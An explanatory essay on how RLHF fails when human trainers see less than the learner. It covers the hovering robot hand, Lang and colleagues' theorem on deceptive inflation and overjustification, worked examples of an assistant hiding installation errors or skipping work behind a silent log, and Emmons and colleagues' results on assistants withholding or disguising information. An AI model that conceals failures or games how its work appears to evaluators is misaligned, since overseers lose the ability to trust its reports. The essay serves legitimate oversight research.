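# Reliability of human feedback when the trainer sees less than the learner

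## How people train machines by feedback, and what it means for the trainer to see less

People train many AI systems, including the language models behind chatbots, by judging what the systems do. A person rewards a piece of behaviour, corrects it, or says which of two pieces is better, and an algorithm adjusts the system to produce more of what the person favoured. The most common version is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Engineers don't have to specify in code what counts as good, but the training depends heavily on what the person sees, which is often only part of what happened. The person may watch a short video of a robot, or read only the final answer of a chatbot that opened several web pages along the way. How reliable this feedback is depends on what a judgment means when the person has seen less than the system has.

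### The learner, its return and the forms of feedback

The learner is the AI system being trained. The trainer is the person whose judgments train it, or the evaluator when the task is only to judge. The learner acts in an environment, which is always in some state, such as the position of every joint of a robot or the contents of every file on a computer. The learner takes an action, the state changes, and this repeats until the episode ends. The learner's policy is its rule for picking actions. A reward is a number for how good a single step is, and the return, written G, is the total reward over an episode. Many formulations give less weight to later rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest average return.

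Training a machine by reward works well when someone can write the reward down. It is much easier to write a program that checks for checkmate than one that checks for a good conversation, and even rewards that look simple can go wrong. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, described a boat-racing game that gave points for passing targets. The learner found a lagoon full of targets and circled there without ever finishing the race.

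So trainers supply the reward by other means, all of which *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats as choices. The simplest is a comparison, in which the person sees two courses of behaviour and picks one. In a demonstration, the person performs the task and so picks one course out of all the possible ones. In a correction, such as a shove to a robot's arm, the person picks one push over every other push. Pressing a reward key indicates that the behaviour was better than the person expected, and pressing a punishment key indicates that it was worse. Even switching a robot off is a choice to have it stay still rather than do whatever it was about to do.

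Every such choice is evidence only about the parts of the return on which the options differ. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that crosses a room with a rug in it. Comparing a path over the rug with a path around it gives information about the rug but not about the destination, because both paths end there. The person also has to know what the options are, since they will not switch off a robot for a mistake they have not noticed.

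### RLHF step by step

In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled the comparison method up to modern neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, and their procedure is still the template.

1. **Collect comparisons.** The learner acts, at first more or less at random. Software cuts pairs of clips from its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and an evaluator picks the better clip, calls a tie, or declares the pair impossible to compare. The record of that judgment is a comparison label. The software discards the incomparable pairs.
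2. **Fit a reward model.** This is a second neural network, which assigns a number to each step of behaviour. The fitting procedure adjusts it until the totals for the two clips predict the evaluators' choices as well as possible.
3. **Train the learner against the reward model.** An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm now searches for behaviour that the reward model scores highly. The new behaviour supplies new clips, and the cycle goes round again.

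Collecting labels throughout training matters. When the team fitted the reward model only to labels from the start of training, the learner in the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played the same volley over and over.

The method needs few labels. Evaluators took three to five seconds per comparison and judged less than 1% of the learner's interactions with its environment. With 700 comparisons, the learner nearly matched reinforcement learning that used the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took an evaluator less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand and got a less elegant flip.

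The standard versions of the robotics tasks penalise large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) reports in its appendix that the experimenters removed these penalties because a person watching a video cannot see torque. That was sensible, but it means the experiment shows comparisons working on tasks from which the experimenters had already removed a part of the reward that evaluators could not see.

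*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes how developers of language models use the same scheme with an extra stage at the start. They first fine-tune the model on curated examples of good responses. Raters then compare responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Finally, developers train the language model to get high scores from the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version. Some variants skip the reward model and optimise directly on the comparison labels, which still come from people.

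### What comparisons reveal when the trainer sees everything

Fitting a reward model requires an assumption about how people's choices depend on quality. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(first preferred) = σ(β(G₁ − G₂)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two courses of behaviour, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The multiplier β sets how strongly the difference between the returns affects the person's choice. Jeon and colleagues interpret β as a measure of how rational the person is, but one can also interpret it as how attentive they are.

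If two behaviours have returns of 3 and 1 and β = 1, the difference is 2 and σ(2) is about 0.88, so the evaluator picks the better behaviour about 88% of the time. That falls to 73% at β = 0.5 and to 55%, barely better than chance, at β = 0.1, although the difference in quality has not changed. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula to assume that one answer in ten is random, because people make mistakes at a roughly constant rate even when the difference is obvious. This caps the predicted preference at 95%.

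Oddly, the mistakes help. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly what a learner could infer from unlimited labels of this kind. If evaluators judge every pair of courses again and again, the frequencies settle on the true probabilities. Because σ always rises and never takes the same value twice, each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in return:

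G₁ − G₂ = (1/β) · ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose β = 1, and evaluators prefer course A to course C 88% of the time and course B to course C 73% of the time. Then A is worth about 2 more than C, and B about 1 more. We still don't know whether C itself is worth 0 or 500, but this doesn't matter for training, because adding a constant to every return doesn't change the best policy. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) conclude in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that, under these assumptions, comparisons completely determine the optimal policy.

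An evaluator who never erred would reveal less than one who sometimes does. Perfect choices give only the order, A over B over C, which isn't enough to tell whether a policy that always produces B is better than one that produces A or C with equal probability. If A, B and C are worth 3, 1 and 0, the second policy is better on average, but if they are worth 1.5, 1 and 0, the first is. Noisy choices distinguish these cases because evaluators err less often when the difference in value is larger.

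Skalse and colleagues stress that the guarantee is fragile. It needs infinite data and depends heavily on this exact form of noise, which real people do not follow. It also determines the return of whole courses but not the reward of each step, since different ways of spreading reward over the steps can produce the same comparisons. The formula also assumes that the evaluator responds to the full course of events, because G₁ and G₂ are the returns of what the learner really did.

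### Four ways to see less

Partial observability means that that last condition fails and the trainer sees only part of the state. The phrase can also describe a learner that is unsure of the state, as in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), but here it always refers to the trainer's limited view. The observation is what the trainer sees, such as a log or a video. The belief is what the trainer thinks happened, given the observation.

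In the clearest case, the trainer lacks data that the learner has. Lang and colleagues point to ChatGPT's web browsing, where users rate an answer without seeing the pages that the system read. They also construct an example in which an assistant installs software and can discard the error messages. If it does, the user sees a log without errors and cannot tell a failed installation from one that the assistant never attempted.

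The contractors in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) faced a simpler version of this problem, a pendulum that could swing off the side of the screen. They were told to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", but they were also given rules for what to assume about events they couldn't see. They were to rate a pendulum that was in view and had not fallen above one that was out of view, and to treat a video-game clip that began just after the player's death as average play.

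A shortage of time or attention is different because the record is complete but the trainer does not get through it. Amodei told Wiblin in 2017 that a person cannot give feedback on every action an AI system takes. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that many evaluators are paid per example, which rewards cutting corners, and they call the result "effective partial observability". *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes comparisons that are hard because the decisive evidence takes a lot of effort to find or is easy to overlook. People choose each option in such a pair about half the time, so the data look the same as they would for a pair of equal quality.

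A trainer may also lack expertise. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, formally separate this from missing data. A trainer may lack access to the full course of behaviour, or may have all of it but be unable to work out the features that matter. In their example, a reader has every line of an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture but cannot tell whether the proof is correct. The problem also affects more ordinary tasks. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and others in which evaluators with no time limit missed over half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries. It is hard to say how common such failures are in ordinary training, partly because developers seldom publish the relevant figures. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) cites a review which found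 that most major RLHF papers omit statistics on annotator agreement from their methods sections.

Finally, the outcome may not have happened yet when the trainer gives feedback. For example, a user might rate a chatbot's advice about a one-year rental contract within a minute of reading it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that feedback given during the interaction favours whatever wins immediate approval, and can mislead when the consequences arrive later.

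Strictly speaking, the trainer lacks perception only when data is missing, because then the facts exist but do not reach the trainer. Delayed outcomes fit the same mathematics, since the trainer has seen only the start of the behaviour and must guess the rest, but the rest has not happened yet and cannot be perceived. Too little time or expertise acts like a lack of perception, because either can leave the trainer with a false belief about what the learner did. These problems need different remedies. A second camera does not help a trainer who cannot check a proof, nor can expertise make up for an empty log. The distinction also matters when reading experiments, because a study in which judges are rushed provides evidence about attention, and about missing data only by analogy.

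### The simulated robot hand

The standard example of the problem comes from the same 2017 work. OpenAI's researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and evaluators judged videos of its attempts. The learner placed the hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball. DeepMind (2020) describes this as specification gaming, in which a system satisfies its objective without doing what its designers meant.

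A video is a flat picture of a three-dimensional scene, and from a single angle a hand in front of a ball looks much like a hand around it. Evaluators preferred clips that looked like a grasp, so the reward model learned to score those clips highly. The reinforcement learning algorithm then found a way to get high scores that was presumably easier than closing the fingers on a ball. This can happen without any intent to deceive on the learner's part. If the team trained the hand as it trained its other simulated robots, the learner and the reward model used positions and velocities from the simulator, so, unlike the evaluators, both had the information needed to tell hovering from grasping.

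More labels would not have helped, because evaluators have no grounds for preferring one of two behaviours that produce the same picture. Even the infinite data assumed in the full-view guarantee would not distinguish them. OpenAI instead added thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth, and reported that this solved the problem. The evidence is an anecdote with a video clip, with no count of how many labels were wrong or how often the hand hovered, but it is enough to show that the failure can happen.

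Evaluators who approved a clip of the hand hovering were wrong about what it did, but they wanted a grasp and believed they saw one, so their label was sound evidence of what they wanted. Lang and Forré observe that someone who knew about this belief could credit the approval to grasping and train the learner to grasp. Standard RLHF instead credits the behaviour that took place, so it rewards the learner for increasing the trainer's overestimate of its performance, a pattern that Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. For any trainer with a partial view, the questions are therefore whether the labels still carry information, and whether that information is about the learner's behaviour or the trainer's beliefs about it.

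## What theory says a learner does when its trainer sees only part

The robot hand that hovered in front of a ball is one case of a partial view misleading RLHF. Lang and colleagues built a mathematical model to find out what form the problem takes in general. Under the model's assumptions, whenever the trainer's partial view leads ordinary RLHF to a policy with less real value than the best one, the trainer overestimates that policy by more than they would overestimate the best policy, underestimates it by less than they would underestimate the best policy, or both.

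### A trainer who judges by what probably happened

In the model, the learner sees the full state at every step, while the trainer sees only observations. The trainer's belief assigns a probability to each course of behaviour that might have produced these observations. The model puts almost no restrictions on this belief. The trainer can be gullible, paranoid or well calibrated, as long as the probabilities add up to 1.

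The trainer judges an observation o by its expected return, written here as V(o). This is the average return of the possible courses, weighted by how likely the trainer thinks each one is. Suppose a log could come from a course worth 10 or from a course worth 0, and the trainer gives the good one a 70% chance. Then V(o) is 7, whichever course really took place. The trainer's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with these expected returns in place of the true ones:

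P(first preferred) = σ(β(V(o₁) − V(o₂)))

If the trainer sees everything, V(o) is simply G, and this is the formula for a full view.

### What ordinary RLHF then maximises

The standard training algorithm treats the labels as judgments of what really happened, and looks for a return function Ĝ that would explain them. With unlimited labels it can solve for differences in return just as it would with a full view, but P now depends on the trainer's expectations, so the solution is

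Ĝ₁ − Ĝ₂ = (1/β) · ln(P / (1 − P)) = V(o₁) − V(o₂)

The return the algorithm assigns to a course is therefore, up to a constant, the value the trainer assigns to what they observe of it. Lang and colleagues call this the observation return function, G_obs. They write J for a policy's average true return and J_obs for its average G_obs. Reinforcement learning against this reward model maximises J_obs, so it selects the policy that looks best to the trainer.

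The derivation assumes that observations are deterministic, meaning that a given course of behaviour always looks the same to the trainer, though many courses may look alike. If observations were noisy, each label frequency would be an average over several possible observations, and the logarithm would no longer undo σ. The result also applies to variants without a reward model, such as direct preference optimisation, because they use the same labels.

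Lang and Forré describe ordinary RLHF as using a wrong model of the trainer's beliefs in the hope that the result will still be good. A correct model would fix some of the errors in J_obs, though not always all of them.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

For a single course of behaviour, the overestimation error E⁺ is the amount by which G_obs exceeds the true return G, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error E⁻ is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero if it doesn't. A policy can have an average above zero for both errors, since some of the courses it produces may look better than they are and others worse.

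Both failures are defined by comparison with a reference policy, which in the main theorem is the policy with the highest true return.

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference, and a higher J_obs.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference, and a lower J.

The word "deceptive" follows Park and others (2024), who define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. As with the robot hand, a learner can meet this definition without intending to deceive anyone.

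A learner overjustifies when it gives the trainer more accurate information at the expense of the task. This is less intuitive as a problem, because more accurate information sounds like a good thing. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who has one hour a week with an advisor. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning. If the student spends the whole hour going through last week's work in detail, the advisor is better informed about it, but they don't get any planning done.

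### Why at least one failure has to happen

The paper's main theorem, Theorem 4.5, compares a policy π* that maximizes J but not J_obs with a policy π_obs that maximizes J_obs but not J. If observations are deterministic, π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π*.

The proof is short. For any course of behaviour, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error is just G_obs − G, since at most one of the errors is above zero. Averaging over all the courses that a policy produces gives

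average E⁺ − average E⁻ = J_obs − J

π_obs has a higher J_obs and a lower J than π*, so the right-hand side is larger for π_obs. The left-hand side must then be larger too, which requires a higher average overestimation error or a lower average underestimation error. Higher overestimation error together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and lower underestimation error together with the lower J is overjustification. The theorem excludes policies that are best on both measures because a tie in J_obs or J would not satisfy these definitions.

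The same algebra limits how bad things can get. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, define a policy's evaluation error as J_obs − J and restate the result as an inequality:

error(π_obs) − error(π*) ≥ J(π*) − J(π_obs)

A worse policy can look best only if the evaluation error favours it over better policies by at least as much as its true return falls short of theirs. Li and colleagues use this difference to work out how heavily to penalise a language-model agent when a monitor catches it deceiving. The condition also implies that an error of any size does no harm if it is the same for every policy. If the errors vary but never exceed some amount in either direction, RLHF loses at most twice that amount in true return.

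The theorem doesn't imply that every partial view causes a failure, because the same policy may be best on both measures. It also doesn't imply that the trainer will overestimate the learner. Lang and colleagues give an example with four actions, which I will describe using made-up values in place of their symbols.

Suppose a learner can take four actions, worth 10, −100, 5 and 4. The trainer thinks all four equally likely, but can't tell the action worth 10 from the one worth −100, or the one worth 5 from the one worth 4. The trainer values the first pair at its average, −45, and the second at 4.5, so RLHF steers the learner to the second pair. If the learner takes the action worth 5, it does slightly better than the trainer thinks, but only half as well as it could. It has avoided the best action because the trainer can't tell it from the worst, and this counts as overjustification.

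### Hiding an error message

Adding numbers to the example of the assistant that can discard error messages shows how the trainer's suspicion determines what the learner does. The learner has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics processors. Installing the drivers is worth 1, and a successful CUDA installation adds 10. A failed one subtracts 5, plus a further r if the learner hid the failure, because the trainer dislikes concealment.

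Once the drivers are in place, the learner can stop, install CUDA with normal logging, or install it while hiding errors. A successful install appears in the log either way. If the log shows the drivers but nothing about CUDA, the trainer assigns probability p_hide to a hidden failure and the remaining probability to the learner having stopped.

The two ways of installing CUDA differ only when the installation fails. With normal logging, the trainer sees the failure and values the log at 1 − 5 = −4. With the errors hidden, the trainer sees the ambiguous log and values it at 1 − p_hide(5 + r). Hiding looks better whenever this is more than −4, which means

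p_hide < 5 / (5 + r)

The table shows what happens if r is 1 and the installation succeeds half the time.

| Policy after installing the drivers | True return J | J_obs if p_hide = 0.1 | J_obs if p_hide = 0.5 | J_obs if p_hide = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 0.4 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Install with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 3 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

Normal logging is truly best, but RLHF selects it only if p_hide is above 5/6, or about 83%. A trainer who thinks the ambiguous log is 80% likely to conceal a failure will still train the learner to conceal failures. This is because a visible failure lowers the learner's reward by 5 for certain, while a silent log lowers it by 6 with a probability of 80%, or by 4.8 on average. If the trainer dislikes concealment more, the threshold falls, to 50% if r is 5 and to 20% if r is 20. However, this dislike affects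 training only to the extent that the trainer suspects concealment.

Suspicion does not always solve the problem, though. If CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, the learner should stop after the drivers, for a return of 1. Trying with normal logging is worth −2.5, and trying while hiding errors is worth −3.4. Yet no value of p_hide leads RLHF to the policy of stopping. Hiding errors always looks better to the trainer than stopping, because it produces either the same log or a visible success. If p_hide is below 5/6, the learner hides errors. If it is above 5/6, the learner makes a logged attempt that will probably fail, because a suspicious trainer would mistake a learner that had stopped for one that was hiding errors. This logged attempt is an example of overjustification, and its return is 3.5 lower than the return from stopping.

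Lang and colleagues checked the threshold by simulation. They fitted a reward model to the choice probabilities of a simulated trainer and computed the best policy for it. The policy switched from hiding to normal logging exactly where the formula predicts. This confirms the algebra but doesn't show how suspicious real trainers are.

### Paying to show a success

In a companion example, the absence of a log message can mean success. The learner installs Python, which is worth 1, and can then try to install NumPy, a numerical library. A successful NumPy install adds 5, and a failed one subtracts 1. By default, the log reports only errors. A verbose setting also reports successes, but it produces a long log that the trainer would rather not read, so a success is worth r less. When the log doesn't mention NumPy, the trainer assigns probability p_default to the learner having installed it with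 default logging, and the remaining probability to the learner not having tried.

Suppose again that r is 1 and that half of all attempts succeed. Default logging is best, with a true return of 3, compared with 2.5 for verbose logging and 1 for stopping after Python. If p_default is below 0.3, RLHF selects verbose logging, which lowers the true return by 0.5 but shows the trainer that the work was done. If p_default is above 0.3, RLHF selects stopping after Python, because the trainer will probably assume that NumPy is installed. A trainer who is 90% sure of this values the silent log at 5.5, which is 4.5 more than its true return.

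Default logging is never the learner's best choice, because stopping leaves the same silent log as a successful run without risking a visible error. The learner therefore skips the job if the trainer trusts a silent log, and otherwise spends effort on proving that it succeeded.

### What the trainer would need to know

In these examples the trainer's belief stays the same whatever the learner does. A trainer with p_hide = 0.5 keeps that suspicion even if the learner hides every failure. Lang and colleagues show that if the trainer instead knows the learner's exact policy and how the environment works, and reasons perfectly from both, then J_obs equals J and both failures disappear.

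The installation example shows why. If the trainer knows that the learner always tries to install CUDA and hides errors, a silent log can only mean a hidden failure, so p_hide is 1 and the trainer correctly values hiding at 3. If the trainer knows that the learner always stops, p_hide is 0 and the trainer correctly values stopping at 1. In general, individual estimates may be wrong, but they average out to the policy's true return. A trainer who knows the policy can even calculate its average return without observing the learner.

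Lang and colleagues rightly call this case unrealistic, because someone who could do the calculation would hardly need RLHF. But it shows that the damage comes from the trainer's beliefs not keeping up with changes in the learner's policy, which a limited view makes possible. A trainer who notices those changes during training and gives new labels should do better than the fixed trainer in the theorem.

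A trainer who reasons well can still train the learner to hide information. In another of their examples, the trainer is a perfect Bayesian reasoner who has only a general idea of which policies are likely. The episode begins in a good or a bad state, by luck, and the trainer can't tell which at first. After a bad start, the learner could collect an extra reward, but doing so would reveal the bad start. RLHF trains it to give up the reward so that the episode looks as if it might have begun well.

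### If people don't choose by the formula

Real people do not choose by the Bradley–Terry formula either, so the algorithm infers something other than G_obs. The theorem then doesn't strictly apply, and thresholds such as 5/6 are no longer reliable. Lang and colleagues call their assumption optimistic because they expect, but do not prove, that problems in practice will be at least as bad as those in the model.

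They prove that no rule for choosing between observations would solve the problem in every case. Suppose the best action yields 10 but fails one time in ten, yielding 0. A safe alternative always yields 1 and looks exactly like the best action succeeding. A third action always yields 0 and looks different. If the trainer's labels favour the appearance that the two better actions share, the learner picks the safe alternative, because it produces that appearance every time. If the labels favour the other appearance, the learner picks the third action. Neither set of labels makes the learner strictly prefer the best action.

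In some cases, however, a trainer can do better by not reporting their honest expectations. In the installation example, if an evaluator rates every log without a CUDA message below a log with a visible failure, regardless of what they believe happened, the learner will log normally. But when CUDA is unlikely to install, the same rule leads the learner to make a pointless attempt with normal logging. OpenAI gave its contractors a similar rule for pendulums that were out of view.

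The model also simplifies by assuming one trainer with fixed values who forms beliefs about the whole course of events, while people usually keep track of only a few features that matter to them. It also stops when the interaction ends. *RLHS* (2025) points out that this omits what users later do because of a false belief. Someone who thinks CUDA is installed may waste a day on an experiment that can't run, and the calculations above leave out that loss.

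### When the learner controls what the person sees

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, include that later decision. In their model, the user acts on what they see, and the assistant's actions can directly change what the user sees. The assistant does as well as possible for the user, unlike a learner trained on mistaken labels. They ask whether even this assistant would ever withhold information.

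The setting is an assistance game, in which a user and an assistant receive the same reward. Only the user knows their own preferences, so the assistant has to infer them. Each may also see things that the other can't. An optimal pair is a user policy and an assistant policy that together earn the highest possible average reward.

In one example, an assistant installs CUDA on a machine where logging is off, and succeeds half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the user doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, the user runs the experiment only after a success and gets 0.5 on average. The optimal assistant therefore reveals errors. The learner trained by RLHF hid them, but in its case the log affected only its own score and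 didn't help the user make a decision.

Emmons and colleagues define interference using an ordering of signals that the statistician David Blackwell developed in the early 1950s. One signal is at least as informative as another if someone who had the first could generate the second from it, perhaps with the help of coin flips, without knowing the true state. An exact temperature is more informative than a light that comes on below freezing, because anyone who knows the temperature can work out whether the light is on, but not the reverse. Some signals, such as the readings from a thermometer and a rain gauge, can't be ranked against each other.

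An action interferes with observations if another action available to the assistant would have had the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward but given the user a strictly more informative signal. This definition excludes cases in which the assistant has to choose between informing the user and getting something else done.

### Withholding information in order to communicate

If the assistant has no private information, meaning that the user can work out everything the assistant sees, there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant never interferes. The proof replaces each interfering action with its more informative alternative. This doesn't make the outcome worse, because the user could always discard the extra information and act exactly as before. The result extends a classic one about single decision-makers, for whom free information never makes the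 best achievable outcome worse.

The result fails once the assistant knows something that the user doesn't. Suppose a user asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant can see which ones are compatible with the other software on the machine. The assistant can't send a message, but it can remove versions from the list. The user picks a version from the list and gets 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. If only one of three available versions is compatible, a user who sees the full list and picks at random succeeds a third of the time. If the assistant removes the two incompatible versions, the user always succeeds. Emmons and colleagues prove that every optimal pair in this game involves interference. The user doesn't need to know about the filtering and can assume the list is complete.

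The filtered list and the suppressed error message look much alike on the terminal, since lines are missing in both cases. An auditor who counted missing lines could not tell a helpful assistant from one that inflates its performance.

The assistant no longer needs to interfere if it can send the user unlimited messages. There is then always an optimal pair of policies in which it reports what it sees and leaves the observations alone. Emmons and colleagues do not think this result settles the matter for chatbots, even though chatbots can explain themselves. The theorem assumes that messages take no time to read and are perfectly understood, while real users have to spend time reading them and may misunderstand.

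In another sense, the filtered list isn't interference at all. A user who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions can learn from the short list which versions are compatible, which they can't learn from the full list. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for policies. A policy interferes if, at some step, the assistant could have followed a different rule with the same effects and rewards that would have been more informative to a user who knew the rule. They prove that every assistance game has an optimal pair of policies without interference in this sense.

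Knowledge of the policy matters here as much as it does in RLHF. A user who knows the assistant's policy and the rules of the game can form calibrated beliefs even when the assistant interferes. The user will be less certain but not systematically wrong, which is why Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception. But users of real assistants rarely know the policy. Finding an optimal pair is also computationally intractable in general, so these theorems describe ideal solutions and don't predict what a training run will produce.

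### Withholding information to learn what the user wants

An assistant may also interfere because it needs information from the user. Suppose a user is choosing between two computers for a job. They care a lot about whether the computer is built around graphics processors or ordinary ones, and slightly about the brand of the ordinary processor. The assistant doesn't know these preferences but will later have to choose a computer for the user, with 10 points at stake.

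If both of today's computers have ordinary processors, the assistant learns only which brand the user prefers. If it disguises one of them as a graphics machine, the user's choice reveals the preference that matters. The user can lose at most 1 point today from the disguise. If the two preferences are equally likely, knowing the right one is worth 5 points more on average than guessing.

An optimal pair without the disguise exists, but it requires an odd convention, such as the user picking the computer on the left, whatever it is, to signal that they like graphics processors. Emmons and colleagues call a user naive if they take the best immediate option whenever their choice doesn't affect the state of the world. They prove that in this game every optimal pair involves either a user who isn't naive or an assistant that interferes, even under the stricter definition of interference for policies.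 Letting the assistant send messages doesn't help, because the user has the missing information. If both can send messages freely, there is always an optimal pair with a naive user and no interference.

This is the most uncomfortable of their examples because the assistant shows the user something false to test them. Within the model this serves the user, but the model includes only the reward from the computers, not the user's interest in not being misled. The assistant could ask the user instead, and Emmons and colleagues defend the example only for assistants that face so many decisions that asking each time would be a burden.

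### Withholding information from a user who makes mistakes

The remaining reason to interfere applies even when neither side has private information. People who choose by the Bradley–Terry formula make more mistakes when the options are close in value. Suppose one of two settings for a command is better by either 1 point or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show the full manual, which states the exact difference, or a short summary, which states only which setting is better. With the summary, the user expects the better setting to be worth 4 points more.

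If β, the attention multiplier, is 1, a user with the summary chooses correctly about 98% of the time and averages 3.93 points. A user with the manual almost never errs when the difference is 7, but errs 27% of the time when it is 1, and averages 3.86 points. The user does better with the summary, even though the manual contains all the same information and more. For any value of β, Emmons and colleagues can construct a game in which the optimal assistant interferes for this reason.

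The gain from withholding is under 2%, and it depends on β. At β = 0.1 the manual does better, 2.60 to 2.39, because an inattentive user benefits greatly from knowing when the stakes are high. Emmons and colleagues prove that more information is never worse if β is close enough to zero. If β is large, withholding is better when the extra information concerns only how much better the best option is. The advantage of withholding shrinks as users become nearly perfect, because they choose correctly either way.

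Emmons and colleagues explain the example by saying that a long manual is easier to misread, but their formula has no term for length. In the formula, mistakes depend entirely on the size of the difference in value, so the example supports shorter documents only if people choose more carelessly when they learn that little is at stake.

Finally, Emmons and colleagues simulated a game in which hiding products has both a drawback and a benefit. Each of five products has two qualities drawn at random between 0 and 1. The user sees one quality of each product, and the assistant sees the other quality of some of them. The assistant can hide products before the user chooses, and both receive the sum of the chosen product's qualities. When the assistant saw nothing that the user didn't, every extra product it hid lowered the average result. The best number of products to hide rose as the assistant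 saw more.

When the assistant could see two of the five qualities and the user chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four products, which in effect made the choice for the user. With more careful users it was better to hide fewer, because hiding a product also discards what the user knows about it. The simulated user drew no conclusions from the absence of hidden products. A person who noticed that products were missing might try to guess why, and whether that would help depends on how well they understood the assistant's policy.

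## What theory says can be recovered from a trainer's partial view

An algorithm that knew what the trainer saw and believed could credit their approval to the behaviour they had in mind, which ordinary RLHF can't do. Lang and colleagues worked out how much such an algorithm could learn from unlimited labels. Sometimes it can recover everything it needs, even though the trainer never sees everything. In other cases the labels fit both what the trainer wants and something the trainer would hate, so more labels of the same kind don't help.

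### Turning labels into equations

With unlimited labels, an algorithm can recover V(o), the return the trainer expects after observation o, up to a constant shared by all observations. V(o) is an average of the possible returns, weighted by the probability the trainer assigns to each, so every observation gives the algorithm one equation about those returns.

Lang and colleagues collect these weights in a belief matrix, B. It has a row for each observation and a column for each course, and each entry is the probability that the trainer gives to that course after that observation. The equations are then

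V = B · G

The algorithm usually learns too few averages to determine the returns. If an observation could come from five courses, the algorithm learns one average of their five returns, which leaves four degrees of freedom. Lang and colleagues prove that if observations are deterministic and at least two courses look the same, B alone never determines the returns.

The structure of the returns can supply the missing information. A return is a sum of rewards for the states the learner passes through, so courses that share states have related returns. The map from rewards to returns, Γ, records how often each course visits each state, and gives later visits less weight if the problem discounts later rewards. Γ rules out the many combinations of returns that no set of rewards could produce.

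Theorem 5.2 puts the two together. A return function G̃ fits all the labels exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + c, where G′ is in ker B ∩ im Γ

The constant c doesn't affect the best policy. The kernel of B (ker B) contains every change to the returns that averages to zero after every observation, so these changes don't affect the trainer's labels. The image of Γ (im Γ) contains every return function that rewards could produce. The ambiguity is the overlap between the two. If it contains only zero, the labels determine the best policy, just as they do with a full view. Otherwise, no algorithm can identify the true return function without further assumptions.

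### When a partial view is enough, and when it isn't

A small example with made-up numbers shows both outcomes. A robot works for two hours and spends each hour either cleaning or waiting. An hour of cleaning is worth c and an hour of waiting is worth w, so Γ gives the four possible courses returns of 2c, c + w, c + w and 2w. The trainer sees only the first hour, and expects the robot to carry on with the same activity 80% of the time. The belief matrix is:

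| What the trainer sees | Clean, clean | Clean, wait | Wait, clean | Wait, wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The trainer values seeing the robot clean at 0.8 × 2c + 0.2 × (c + w), or 1.8c + 0.2w, and seeing it wait at 0.2c + 1.8w. The difference is 1.6(c − w). If β = 1 and the trainer prefers the cleaning robot 96% of the time, this difference is 3.2, so c − w = 2. The algorithm can infer that the robot should clean for both hours. Ordinary RLHF, if it scored each course as a whole, would attribute the entire 3.2 to the first hour. The robot would then have no incentive to keep cleaning once the trainer stopped watching.

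B provides only two equations for four returns. Γ supplies the remaining constraints, because it requires an hour of cleaning to be worth the same whether or not the trainer is watching. If cleaning and waiting could have different values in the second hour than in the first, many combinations of values would fit the labels.

Now suppose the trainer is certain that the robot alternates between cleaning and waiting. They value both observations at c + w, so they choose each one half the time, whatever c and w are. The labels are the same whether cleaning is worth 2 and waiting 0 or the reverse. An algorithm that settled on the reverse would train the robot to wait for both hours. In the notation of the theorem, G′ adds some amount to the return of cleaning twice and subtracts the same amount from the return of waiting twice. This change doesn't affect the labels because the trainer thinks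 neither course ever happens.

The trainer sees equally little in both cases, and only their belief differs. That belief doesn't have to be accurate. Even if the real robot always alternated, the algorithm could still recover c − w from the labels of the trainer with the 80% expectation, as long as it knew about that expectation.

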